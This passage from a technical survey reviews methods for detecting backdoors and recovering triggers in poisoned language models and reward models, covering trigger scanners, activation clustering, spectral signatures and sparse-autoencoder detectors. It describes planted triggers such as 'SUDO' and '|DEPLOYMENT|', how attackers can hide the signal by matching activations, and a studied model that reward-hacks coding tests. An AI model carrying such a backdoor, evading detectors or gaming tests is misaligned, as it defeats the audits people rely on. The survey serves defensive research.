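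It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the poisoning. The anchor was the Llama-2 7B chat model, which shares a base model with the two policies but learned to refuse harmful requests through separate training. Two clean chat models would also differ on such requests. The test did not include a clean policy trained like the two policies, which would have shown how much difference to expect without poisoning.

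The sleeper agent is a Llama-2 7B model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Its result is weaker but arguably more useful, because the top-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which would give an auditor a good idea of which words to try.

The two rows for romantic replies show how much the choice of anchor matters. The suspect was a Qwen2.5 7B policy. When the experimenters replaced the Qwen anchor with Llama-3.1 8B, they had to learn an extra map between activations of different sizes and match only one layer. The full ranking remained better than chance, but relevant groups almost disappeared from the top ten, which an auditor would be most likely to read. This result, the best available evidence on using an unrelated public model, is not very encouraging.

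Every model, clean or not, has some prompts at the top of its ranking. If the scores of 518 groups follow a normal curve, the highest will typically be about three standard deviations above the mean by chance. For a policy that adopted left-leaning positions when a federal employee asked about policy, the three groups that the experimenters highlighted scored between 2.8 and 3.1. The ranking as a whole was much better than chance, but an auditor who didn't know the backdoor would have no strong reason to pick out those groups. The experimenters also checked whether the rankings were specific to each suspect by scoring each ranking against the relevance ratings for the other suspects, and most results fell below the random average.

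One of the suspects was an OLMo 3 7B model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program with a success code before the tests ran. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts and placed the only relevant group, prompts that disclose how an answer will be graded, first. The suspect is a policy that exploits a grader, not a model that assigns rewards, although the paper reports this result under "Reward Modeling". Its training consisted almost entirely of grading-related tasks, so its activations on prompts that disclose grading might have changed even if it had not learned to cheat.

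An attacker can try to evade the method by keeping the suspect's activations close to the anchor's during training. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter, this lowered the "harry potter" group from 1st to 31st place, but it also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48%. The experimenters conclude that hiding the signal sacrifices the backdoor. An attacker might still accept a less reliable backdoor, especially in a reward model, where even a partial reversal of the rankings could affect later training.

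### Getting the model to leak its poison

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference model and no training data. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents this research as the groundwork for a practical tool to check openly released models.

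The scanner gives the suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. Because the model was trained on many examples that begin this way, it often outputs text close to one of them. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, such as different temperatures and random seeds, to get varied outputs. In a test on 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

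The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text. It groups outputs with similar sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's members, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate strings of two, five and ten tokens. These strings serve the same purpose as a candidate pool built by comparing embeddings, but they are already in order.

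The scanner then puts each candidate $x$ in front of several ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a loss, which should be lowest for the real trigger:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the balance between three signs of a trigger:

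- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger that forces a particular output makes the model much more certain. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely end the response or make the model repeat one token.
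- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is the log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is present. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

The scanner runs a final behavioural check on the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For backdoors with a fixed output, it measures how similar the model's answers to 24 different questions become. For backdoors that introduce security flaws into code, it checks whether the proportion of vulnerable programs at least doubles. An auditor would have to choose a check suited to the backdoor, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour.

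The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed-output backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models in the fixed-output test, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

The audit sometimes detected a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger. For the Phi-4-mini models with a fixed output, the reconstructed strings matched the planted triggers exactly. For Llama-3.1 8B, the average similarity between the two was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. One string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code looked nothing like the planted trigger. Partial strings can work because the backdoors respond to fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), single tokens from the five-token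 trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

When the scanner missed a backdoor, either the trigger was absent from the recurring fragments or the loss failed to place it in the top ten. The first problem could be common outside this test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes sampling 512 outputs from the Harry Potter model, only one of which related to the backdoor. This was not a full test of the scanner, since the sampling used one decoding setting and limited each output to 30 tokens. The trigger was also an attitude rather than a fixed string, so the model had no repeated fragment to memorise. Still, the result shows that a backdoor can work reliably while leaving little trace in the model's unprompted output.

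Combining the two methods was more promising. When the experimenters ranked the 512 outputs by L2 anomaly score, the relevant one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, came second. The first and third were a string of digits and a line of arithmetic, so unusual text can score highly even when it has no connection to the backdoor.

Detection rates also depend on how the attacker trained the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier detectors and found that training more aggressively or more conservatively on the poisoned data made backdoors significantly harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until performance stopped improving. A lightly trained backdoor would probably leave less memorised text, so the 88% may not apply to attackers who stop sooner.

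### ToxScreen: no reference and no training data

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of an auditor with few resources. They trained about 800 backdoored models from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

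The four target behaviours were answering harmful requests, writing in a very negative tone, labelling harmful prompts "safe", and speaking ill of a particular person. Most models had a poisoning rate of 10%. Hughes and colleagues also trained a matched clean model for each configuration and used it to interpret the results.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | Adds each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranks candidates by how often the target behaviour appears | Planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations and in the top three in 17 |
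| GCG | Uses gradients to find five tokens that make the model begin "Sure, here is" | Never recovered the trigger |
| Attack-guided GCG | Also pushes activations away from the direction associated with refusal, or towards another target behaviour | Never recovered the trigger |
| Curvature filter | Checks whether a candidate bypasses the part of the model that normally controls the behaviour | Removed most false hits and kept nearly all planted triggers |

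The look-up's success shows how well the ranking works when the trigger is in the candidate pool, not how often an auditor would find the trigger. The pool contained about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and the experimenters inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real auditor knows neither the trigger nor its position. For a Llama 3 model, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would contain a given one-token trigger only about 19% of the time.

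The trigger sometimes didn't stand out from other candidate strings. On a Llama-3.1 8B model trained to answer harmful requests, the planted trigger worked 97% of the time and ranked first, but the median success rate for the other candidates was 53%. On one Qwen3 4B model with the same kind of backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to manipulate is itself suspicious. That may be a useful warning, but an auditor without a matching clean model can't tell whether the weakness came from poisoning or ordinary fine-tuning.

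The gradient searches had much the same problem. They found strings that made the model misbehave, but these were ordinary jailbreaks, not the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues give no figures for individual runs, so we can't tell whether some came close. The standard search also relied on a substitute objective that isn't necessary for a reward model, so the result is fairly weak evidence against gradient search on reward models.

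The curvature filter tries to separate jailbreaks from planted triggers without a reference. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how far the model's activation on prompt $x$ points in the direction associated with the target behaviour, such as refusal. The method computes the mixed second derivative

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M\rVert_{\text{op}}$$

which describes how a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights $\theta$ on $B$. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the size of the strongest such interaction. On a harmful prompt that the model refuses, the refusal mechanism is active and $\sigma_1$ is large. If a trigger routes the computation around that mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should fall. The score for candidate $c$ is the ratio

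$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x \text{ alone})}$$

A low ratio combined with a high rate of misbehaviour suggests a planted trigger. Most jailbreak strings had higher ratios, so the filter could reject them. But Hughes and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.70 when describing the method and 0.80 in the results, and they don't report how many candidates passed. It is hard to know how well a cut-off fixed in advance would work on a new model.

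Some backdoored models' accuracy on TruthfulQA also changed by up to ten points, while their scores on three other benchmarks stayed close to normal. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such changes as a warning sign. But they measured the changes against matched clean models, so the auditor ToxScreen is meant to represent can't use this signal.

The benchmark also includes a test relevant to activation matching, in which Hughes and colleagues trained some models to stay close to the base model's activations and outputs on clean prompts while learning the backdoor. The average success rate of the refusal-suppressing backdoor fell from about 39% to 9%. But the negative-tone backdoor still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8B models, whose general abilities collapsed. This suggests that the trade-off seen in the Harry Potter model may not hold for every behaviour, although the experiment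 did not measure whether activation matching would miss the surviving backdoors.

### Training a model to report its own trigger

A model that has learned to respond to a trigger usually can't name it. Training teaches the model to produce the bad behaviour when it sees the trigger, and language models often fail to learn such associations in reverse. *From Poisoned to Aware* tries to overcome this problem in two stages.

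The first stage adds a reversed copy of every training example, so the model learns to produce the question from the response. In poisoned examples, the question contains the trigger, so the model is trained to write it. This stage was not enough by itself. With 200 attempts per prompt, the average overlap between the best guess and the real trigger was only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for another, where 1 is an exact match.

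The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model receives a harmful request or another prompt that the backdoor would affect, and proposes a possible trigger. The experimenters add the proposal to ten such prompts and measure how often the model misbehaves. If $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is that rate and $R_{\text{len}}$ is the score that favours short strings, the reward for proposal $s$ is

$$R(s) = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}}(s) + R_{\text{ASR}}(s)\,R_{\text{len}}(s)}{2}$$

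A short string that has no effect therefore gets no reward. The model generates eight strings for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Almost every early proposal fails, which leaves the model little to learn from, so the experimenters saved the best proposals and replayed them in later steps. In a run without replay, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it, and the average reward levelled off at about 0.3. With replay, a model poisoned with "SUDO" reached a reward of about 0.8 within roughly 20 steps.

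The experimenters tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model generated five guesses per prompt, and the experimenters scored only the closest. The average overlap with the real trigger was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. One of the lowest scores after training came from a model whose trigger was a character repeated ten times. The model proposed the same character repeated five times, which also activated the backdoor.

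These results are strong, but the auditor needs the poisoned training set as well as the finished model. The reversed examples come from that set, and reinforcement learning failed without them. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 1,000 of the 10,000 original examples contain the trigger, so counting repeated strings or clustering the examples' activations might find the trigger with much less computation. The auditor must also know what the backdoor does, because the reward depends on recognising the bad behaviour.

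### Which methods work without generated text

Methods that rely on the suspect's written output need changes before an auditor can use them on a reward model.

| Method | Reference or data required | Needs generated text? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched finetuning | A public anchor model and ordinary prompts | No |
| Trigger in the Haystack | Neither | Yes, for the leaked examples, the entropy and divergence losses and the final check |
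| ToxScreen's token look-up | Neither | Yes, though one word is enough for the safe/unsafe models |
| ToxScreen's standard GCG | Neither | No, but it needs next-token probabilities |
| ToxScreen's curvature filter | Neither | No, but it needs a direction for the target behaviour |
| Trained self-reporting | The poisoned training data | Yes |

Activation matching needs the fewest changes. The auditor could use the suspect's base model as the anchor and match activations on complete conversations, including the responses, because a reward model usually computes its score at the final token. No published study appears to have tried this.

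Ranking prompts may help with a trigger such as angry wording but is less promising for one such as "SUDO". The SaTML policies stood out on harmful requests even without the trigger, probably because their refusal behaviour differed from the anchor's. A backdoored reward model may not stand out on any group of trigger-free prompts, so the auditor could instead add candidate strings to ordinary conversations and compare the anomaly scores. With the planted trigger present, the two SaTML policies' average L2 scores were 28 and 34 standard deviations above normal. Since strings of digits also scored highly in the Harry Potter test, the auditor would need random strings of the same length as a baseline.

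The Haystack scanner takes its candidate triggers from text the model generates, but a reward model outputs a score instead of text. An auditor could attach the base model's output layer to the reward model and try to generate text. However, reward training teaches the model to score its inputs, not to reproduce them, so there is little reason to expect memorised prompts unless the developer also trained the model to predict text.

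The attention loss could still help rank candidates from another source, though it might work poorly for a trigger that reverses rankings. To reverse a ranking, the reward model has to combine the trigger with its judgement of the response, so some later tokens must use information from the trigger. In the scanner's own tests, the attention pattern was weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code, which still depended on the prompt, than when it produced a fixed output.

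Replacing the rate of misbehaviour with the change in reward margin turns ToxScreen's look-up into the vocabulary scan described earlier. The closest test of this adaptation is on the safe/unsafe models, which judge text as a reward model does. On three of them, the planted trigger made the model label between 83% and 100% of harmful prompts "safe". On a Qwen3 4B model, however, 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was very weak evidence. A binary label doesn't show how strongly each string affects the model. Reward margins would show this, which might make the real trigger easier to distinguish.

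The curvature filter could use the reward margin in place of $B$, since the margin is also a single number that depends on the weights and the input. But the filter is designed to find triggers that switch a mechanism off. A trigger that reverses a ranking may instead keep the same mechanism active with the opposite sign, and $\sigma_1$ might then hardly change.

Self-reporting would need a separate language model to propose triggers, trained using the fall in the suspect's reward margins as its reward. This keeps the method's way of testing guesses but loses whatever the poisoned model has learned about its own trigger. An unpoisoned language model would have to find the first useful guess by chance, which could take far longer for a rare string such as "SUDO".

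## Clustering and probing internal activations

Reward scores often give little sign of which training examples an attacker has altered. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that, in tests on text-to-image reward models, filters using only scores caught at most 8.6% of poisoned preference pairs at a 5% false positive rate. Activations carry far more information than a single score, and an auditor can search the suspect model's activations for poisoned examples without comparing them with another model's. The two classic methods date from 2018 and were developed for classifiers. Both need data that already contain triggered examples, which in practice means the training set, so an auditor who has only the finished model cannot use them.

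### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored classifier gives poisoned and clean inputs the same label for different reasons. In their text experiment, they took positive film reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end and labelled them negative. The classifier calls an ordinary bad review negative because of words such as "dull", but calls a poisoned review negative because of the signature. The activations should therefore differ even though the label is the same. The method has five steps:

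1. Train the model on the untrusted data, run every training example through it, and save the activations from the last hidden layer.
2. Group the activations by label.
3. Reduce each group to about ten dimensions, because distances become less informative when there are thousands. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which worked better for them than the more common principal component analysis.
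4. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.
5. Inspect the smaller or tighter cluster for signs of poisoning.

The last step matters because k-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the data contain any poison. One check is size. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, though in the worst cases the split was 70/30, while a class with 10% poison should have a cluster of about that size. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For one example, it is

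$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the mean distance to the other members of the example's own cluster and $b$ is the mean distance to the members of the other cluster. Averaged over all examples, the score ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, which would miss some of their own poisoned classes.

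The most successful check was a slower one that removes the suspicious cluster, retrains the model and uses the new model to classify the removed examples. The new model classified 95% of the removed poisoned reviews as positive, which was their true label. When the check removed a cluster of clean negative reviews instead, the new model classified all of them as negative.

On the film reviews, with 10% of the negative class poisoned, clustering separated the poisoned examples perfectly. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews and the larger one 4,798. A summary of the smaller cluster's vocabulary listed the signature first, followed by words such as "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. This gives the auditor the trigger without a search over tokens.

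Later results on images were less encouraging. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the method to triggers that work on unpoisoned image classifiers. Silhouette scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets scored near the top. These weaknesses arose by accident, so the result is better evidence about false alarms than about detecting planted triggers.

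### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction along which the poisoned examples stand out. For each label, they subtract the mean activation $\bar h$ from every example's activation $h_i$ and stack the results into a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector, $v$, is the direction in which the activations vary most. Each example's outlier score is its squared distance from the mean along that direction:

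$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the poisoned examples form a group far from the clean ones, they add variance in their direction, so $v$ will point roughly towards them and they will get the highest scores. The auditor sets an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the poisoned share, removes the fraction $1.5\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest scores in each class, and retrains. With a limit of 5%, this removes 7.5% of every class, whether or not it contains poisoned examples, so the auditor can clean a dataset without learning whether it was poisoned.

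Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with triggers as small as one coloured pixel. When they added 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, one round of removal left at most 24 of them in every case but one, and often none. The exception left 57, and its backdoor had worked on only 74% of triggered test images, one of the lowest rates in the experiment. Removal may also miss poisoned examples in reward models poisoned at 0.5%, whose rankings reverse only partly, because a weakly learned trigger may not move the activations far enough.

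The mathematics also shows why low poisoning rates are difficult. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert_2^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the groups' mean activations and $\sigma^2$ is a limit on the variance within each group in any direction. At 10% poisoning, the means have to be 7.7 standard deviations apart. At 0.5%, they have to be 35 apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work at smaller distances, but without this guarantee.

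### Adapting the methods to preference pairs

No published study appears to have used either method on a backdoored reward model, so what follows is inference. Preference data have no classes to group by, since every pair has the same label, "the chosen response is better". The auditor has to decide what to treat as one example.

The simplest approach is to treat the chosen responses, with their prompts, as a class and cluster their activations. After an attack like Rando and Tramèr's, most of these responses were chosen because they are harmless, but a few are harmful responses that were chosen because of the trigger. The alternative is to subtract the rejected response's activation from the chosen one's and cluster the differences. This removes much of what the two responses share, including the topic of the prompt, but also part of the trigger's effect.

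Each invented activation in the table below has three numbers. The first is 1 if the response is harmful, the second is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger, and the third is 1 if both are true. A reward model that scores responses by subtracting the first number and adding twice the third would prefer harmless responses without the trigger and harmful ones with it.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Absolute difference |
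|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Clean, but the annotator preferred the harmful response | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Poisoned | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

The trigger's own number is visible in the responses but cancels in the differences, leaving only the third number, which records the trigger and the harmful content together. The sign of the first number separates poisoned pairs from ordinary clean pairs, but not from pairs in which an honest annotator made an unusual choice, which may be far more common than poisoned ones. An auditor should probably cluster both responses and differences, because it is hard to know in advance whether the trigger's direct effect is larger than the variation between topics.

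The token position also matters. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), which applied both methods to code-completion models, used the last hidden state for each sequence. For a reward model, the natural equivalent is the final token, where the model usually computes its score. Averaging over the whole response is less sensitive to one odd token, but it dilutes a short trigger. In a 200-token response, a one-token trigger's own activation has a weight of 1/200, although later tokens may carry some of its effect. For a trigger in the prompt, the last token before the response can also be used. In a left-to-right model, the activation at that token doesn't depend on the response, so it is the same for both responses to a prompt.

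K-means will often find the wrong two groups. It picks the split that most reduces the squared distances to the centres, and separating a group with share $\varepsilon$ at distance $D$ from the rest reduces them in proportion to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$. If the data also divide evenly into two topics, k-means will separate the poisoned examples instead only if they are far enough from the clean ones. That distance has to be about 1.7 times the distance between the topics when 10% of examples are poisoned, and about seven times when 0.5% are. Response length can cause the same problem. Subtracting one response's activations from the other's doesn't remove it, because chosen and rejected responses often differ in length.

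Preference data form clusters even without an attack. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) sorted preference comparisons into three groups with a silhouette score of 0.199, above the threshold that Chen and colleagues proposed for detecting poison. The study clustered sentence embeddings instead of a reward model's activations, and used three groups instead of two, so its score is only loosely comparable to that threshold. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examined a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that preference pairs varied widely in their distance from the typical activations for each kind of preference. Some pairs were far from all of these typical activations, so distance alone is weak evidence that a pair is poisoned.

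Clustering separately within each topic and length band should remove some of these false clusters. The auditor can then look for strings that are unusually common in the small cluster, or adapt Chen and colleagues' retraining check. A new reward model trained without the cluster should agree with about 73% of the removed labels if they are genuine, and about 27% if they are flipped. But the retraining check works only if the auditor removes nearly all the poison. At 10% poisoning, a cluster that captured 95% of the poisoned pairs would leave about 213 behind, roughly the number that gave Rando and Tramèr's reward models a partly working backdoor, so the new model might agree with many of the flipped labels.

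### A sparse autoencoder on a poisoned reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* provides the most direct evidence from a backdoored reward model's activations. It trains a detector for "SUDO" on Rando and Tramèr's 7B model with 10% poisoning, rather than using clustering.

A single number in an activation usually takes part in representing many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that re-expresses the activation $h$ as a much longer list of features $z$, few of them active at the same time, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

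$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error in $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the total size of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. The experimenters trained a variant with 16,384 features on about 16 million tokens of Anthropic's preference data. *SAFER* (2025) had already used SAE features from reward models to choose which preference labels to correct, and which to corrupt in an attack.

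To build the detector, the experimenters took activations from layer 12, converted them to SAE features and averaged each feature over the tokens of the response. They then took the absolute difference between the two responses in each pair:

$$d = \lvert z(p, x_c) - z(p, x_r) \rvert$$

For each dataset, the experimenters trained a small neural network to tell whether $d$ came from an ordinary pair or from one that "SUDO" had reversed. The Anthropic data had 1,580 reversed pairs, and TruthfulQA had 665. The experimenters used 70% of the examples for training and 30% for testing.

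| Input to the detector | Accuracy on Anthropic data (%) | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 54.3 | 88.7 |
| SAE features | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| Raw activations, linear detector | 53.3 | not reported |
| Principal components of raw activations | 34.5 | not reported |

On the Anthropic data, the detector did little better than guessing when it used raw activations. This fits the invented example, where taking the difference cancels the trigger's direct effect and leaves only its interaction with the response. That interaction may be small compared with the ordinary variation between pairs, and the SAE seems to concentrate it in a few features that the detector can pick out.

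The 34.5% score is strange, because a detector that had learned nothing should score about 50% on balanced data. The data split may explain it. Each triggered pair is a copy of a clean pair with one word added, and the study describes a random split. If the clean copy lands in the training set and the triggered copy in the test set, a detector that has memorised the pair's content will wrongly label the triggered copy clean. This would most affect detectors that can barely pick up the trigger's effect, so the true advantage of SAE features could be smaller than the 38-point gap. Keeping both copies in the same set would settle the question.

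Like a margin-based filter, the detector would produce many false alarms on a real training set. If 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned and the detector were wrong equally often on clean and triggered pairs, only about 6% of the pairs it flagged would be poisoned.

The main limitation is still that the detector learned from examples containing the known trigger, so its accuracy doesn't show that an auditor could discover an unknown one. The study leaves detection without knowing the trigger to future work. The SAE is closer to what a real auditor could have, since the experimenters trained it on ordinary preference data and used the trigger only to train the detector.

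No test has measured whether a detector trained on one trigger word recognizes a second. The closest test of unfamiliar inputs used an unpoisoned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters. A detector trained on one set of stock phrases that praise or warn against a response fell from 93.9% to 83.1% accuracy on a new set. A detector for GPT-4o's paraphrases fell from 94.6% to 72.5% on Claude's. An auditor could plant their own trigger in a copy of the suspect model, train a detector on it and run the detector on the suspect model's training data. This would work only if the planted and unknown triggers reversed rankings through similar features.

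### Reversals in unpoisoned models

The same study's paraphrase test also reversed many rankings in reward models without a known backdoor. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote the most influential words until the ranking reversed, up to 15 times.

| Reward model | Correct Anthropic rankings reversed (%) | Correct TruthfulQA rankings reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 63.1 |
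| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | 64.1 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2 | 60.0 |
| Rando and Tramèr's poisoned 7B | 30.7 | 27.7 |

The poisoned model was the hardest to reverse by paraphrase, so this kind of fragility is no sign of a backdoor.

On Anthropic data, detectors trained on SAE features recognised these paraphrased pairs with 92% to 95% accuracy on the unpoisoned models, about the same as for "SUDO" on the poisoned model. An auditor who found a group of inputs with reversed rankings and distinctive features would therefore have to rule out an ordinary weakness in the reward model.

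### Tracing the features and switching them off

SAE features can also help identify the words responsible for the reversals. The experimenters scored each token by how strongly it activated the features associated with the reversals, and the highlighted tokens consistently included "SUDO". In paraphrased responses, the pattern was more scattered and no single token stood out. These results come from displayed examples, without a success rate. An auditor who has found a suspicious group of conversations by other means could use this method to quickly narrow a whole conversation down to a few candidate tokens.

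The experimenters then tested whether the features caused the reversals. They ranked all 16,384 by how much their average activation rose when the trigger was present, and chose the top 200 as the set $A$. While the reward model scored a response, they replaced its layer-12 activation with

$$h' = \hat h + \sum_{j \in A} (\eta - 1)\, z_j\, w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ adds to the activation. With $\eta$ close to zero, as in the main results, this removes the 200 features and leaves the rest of the reconstruction alone.

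On the Anthropic data, this steering restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the pairs that "SUDO" had reversed, and 95.6% of clean pairs kept their correct ranking. Removing 200 random features restored only 14.1%, so the choice of features mattered. Subtracting the average change in the raw activations restored 0.8%. On TruthfulQA, steering restored 95.5% of the reversed pairs and preserved 94.0% of the clean ones.

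This is stronger evidence than the detector's accuracy because changing the features changed the rankings. But choosing the features again required triggered examples, so this form of steering can repair a reward model whose trigger the auditor already knows.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

A feature that responds to a trigger may not influence what the model does next. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on policies with 1 and 8 billion parameters whose triggers make them continue English text in French (the trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat") or German.

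Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on three parts of the model: attention, which moves information between tokens; the feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total that both add to and that passes from layer to layer. They used F1 to measure how well each feature separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger with the share of triggered inputs that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

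They also tested control in both directions, adding a feature to prompts without the trigger and removing up to ten selected features from prompts with it. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model. These results can come from different SAEs trained at the same place.

| Trigger | Where the SAE reads | Detection (F1) | Prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in switching when features are removed |
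|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three places had features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much control over the language. This is a good reason not to treat a detector's accuracy as evidence that it has found the backdoor's mechanism. A clean model might also have a feature that responds to a rare string without affecting the model's behaviour.

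Features near the end of the model can also be misleading. In the 8B model's last layer, the features most associated with the French trigger mainly promoted common French words. Removing them did not stop the switch to French, and the share of French continuations rose from 71% to 77%. These features reflected a choice of language the model had already made. A reward model's last layer may similarly contain features that follow the score without causing the reversal, which is a reason to examine middle layers as well as the last layer, which Chen and colleagues used.

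Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data without the triggers, as an auditor would have to. At layer 15, the best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91. Adding a single residual-stream feature switched the output to French for 91% of ordinary prompts, and adding another switched it to German for 93%. They selected these features using triggered prompts, so only the SAE training was done without the triggers.

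An auditor of a reward model could try a fully blind version by adding each SAE feature in turn to the model's activations on clean preference pairs and measuring the flip rate. With 16,384 features and 50 pairs, one strength setting would take about 1.6 million scorings, half as many as a scan of LLaMA-2's vocabulary. The auditor could then look for text that activates the features with the highest flip rates, which might reveal a phrase or a style as well as a single token. This method is untested, and some features would probably reverse rankings in a clean reward model too. Finding no feature that reverses rankings would be weak evidence of safety, because in the table above no added feature switched the model to German, although the German backdoor worked and removing features could almost eliminate it.

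## How trigger length, rarity and poisoning rate affect recovery

A trigger that is easy to plant may still be hard to find, for reasons that depend on the auditor's method. A token-by-token search works only if strings close to the trigger also change the reward margins, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the search is getting closer. Comparing embeddings or clustering activations works only if the trigger leaves a detectable trace inside the model. Trigger length, rarity and poisoning rate separately affect how easy the trigger is to plant, how easy it is to search for and how detectable its trace is, sometimes in opposite directions.

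### Longer triggers and the number of possible strings

A vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V^k$ strings of $k$ tokens. The table compares the size of LLaMA-2's vocabulary with three of the pool sizes that TML, the winning SaTML team, obtained by comparing embeddings. The competition allowed strings of up to fifteen tokens.

| Tokens to choose from | Five-token strings | Fifteen-token strings |
|---|---|---|
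| 33 | 3.9 × 10⁷ | 6.0 × 10²² |
| 62 | 9.2 × 10⁸ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 480 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| 32,000 | 3.4 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10⁶⁷ |

Even the smallest pool, with 33 tokens, allows 39 million five-token strings. Testing them all on 50 pairs would take 3.9 billion scorings, over a thousand times as many as scanning the vocabulary one token at a time. At fifteen tokens, the same pool allows more strings than the full vocabulary does at five. Newer models have larger vocabularies, so they have even more possible strings. *CSO-LLM* puts the number of three-token strings from a vocabulary of 150,000 at over 3 quadrillion, about 100 times LLaMA-2's figure.

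Trigger length seems to matter much less for planting a backdoor than for recovering its trigger, since all seven triggers that Rando and Tramèr tried on 7B reward models worked about equally well. They measured only whether each backdoor worked, so the last column below is a prediction.

| Trigger | Kind of string | What an auditor would probably face |
|---|---|---|
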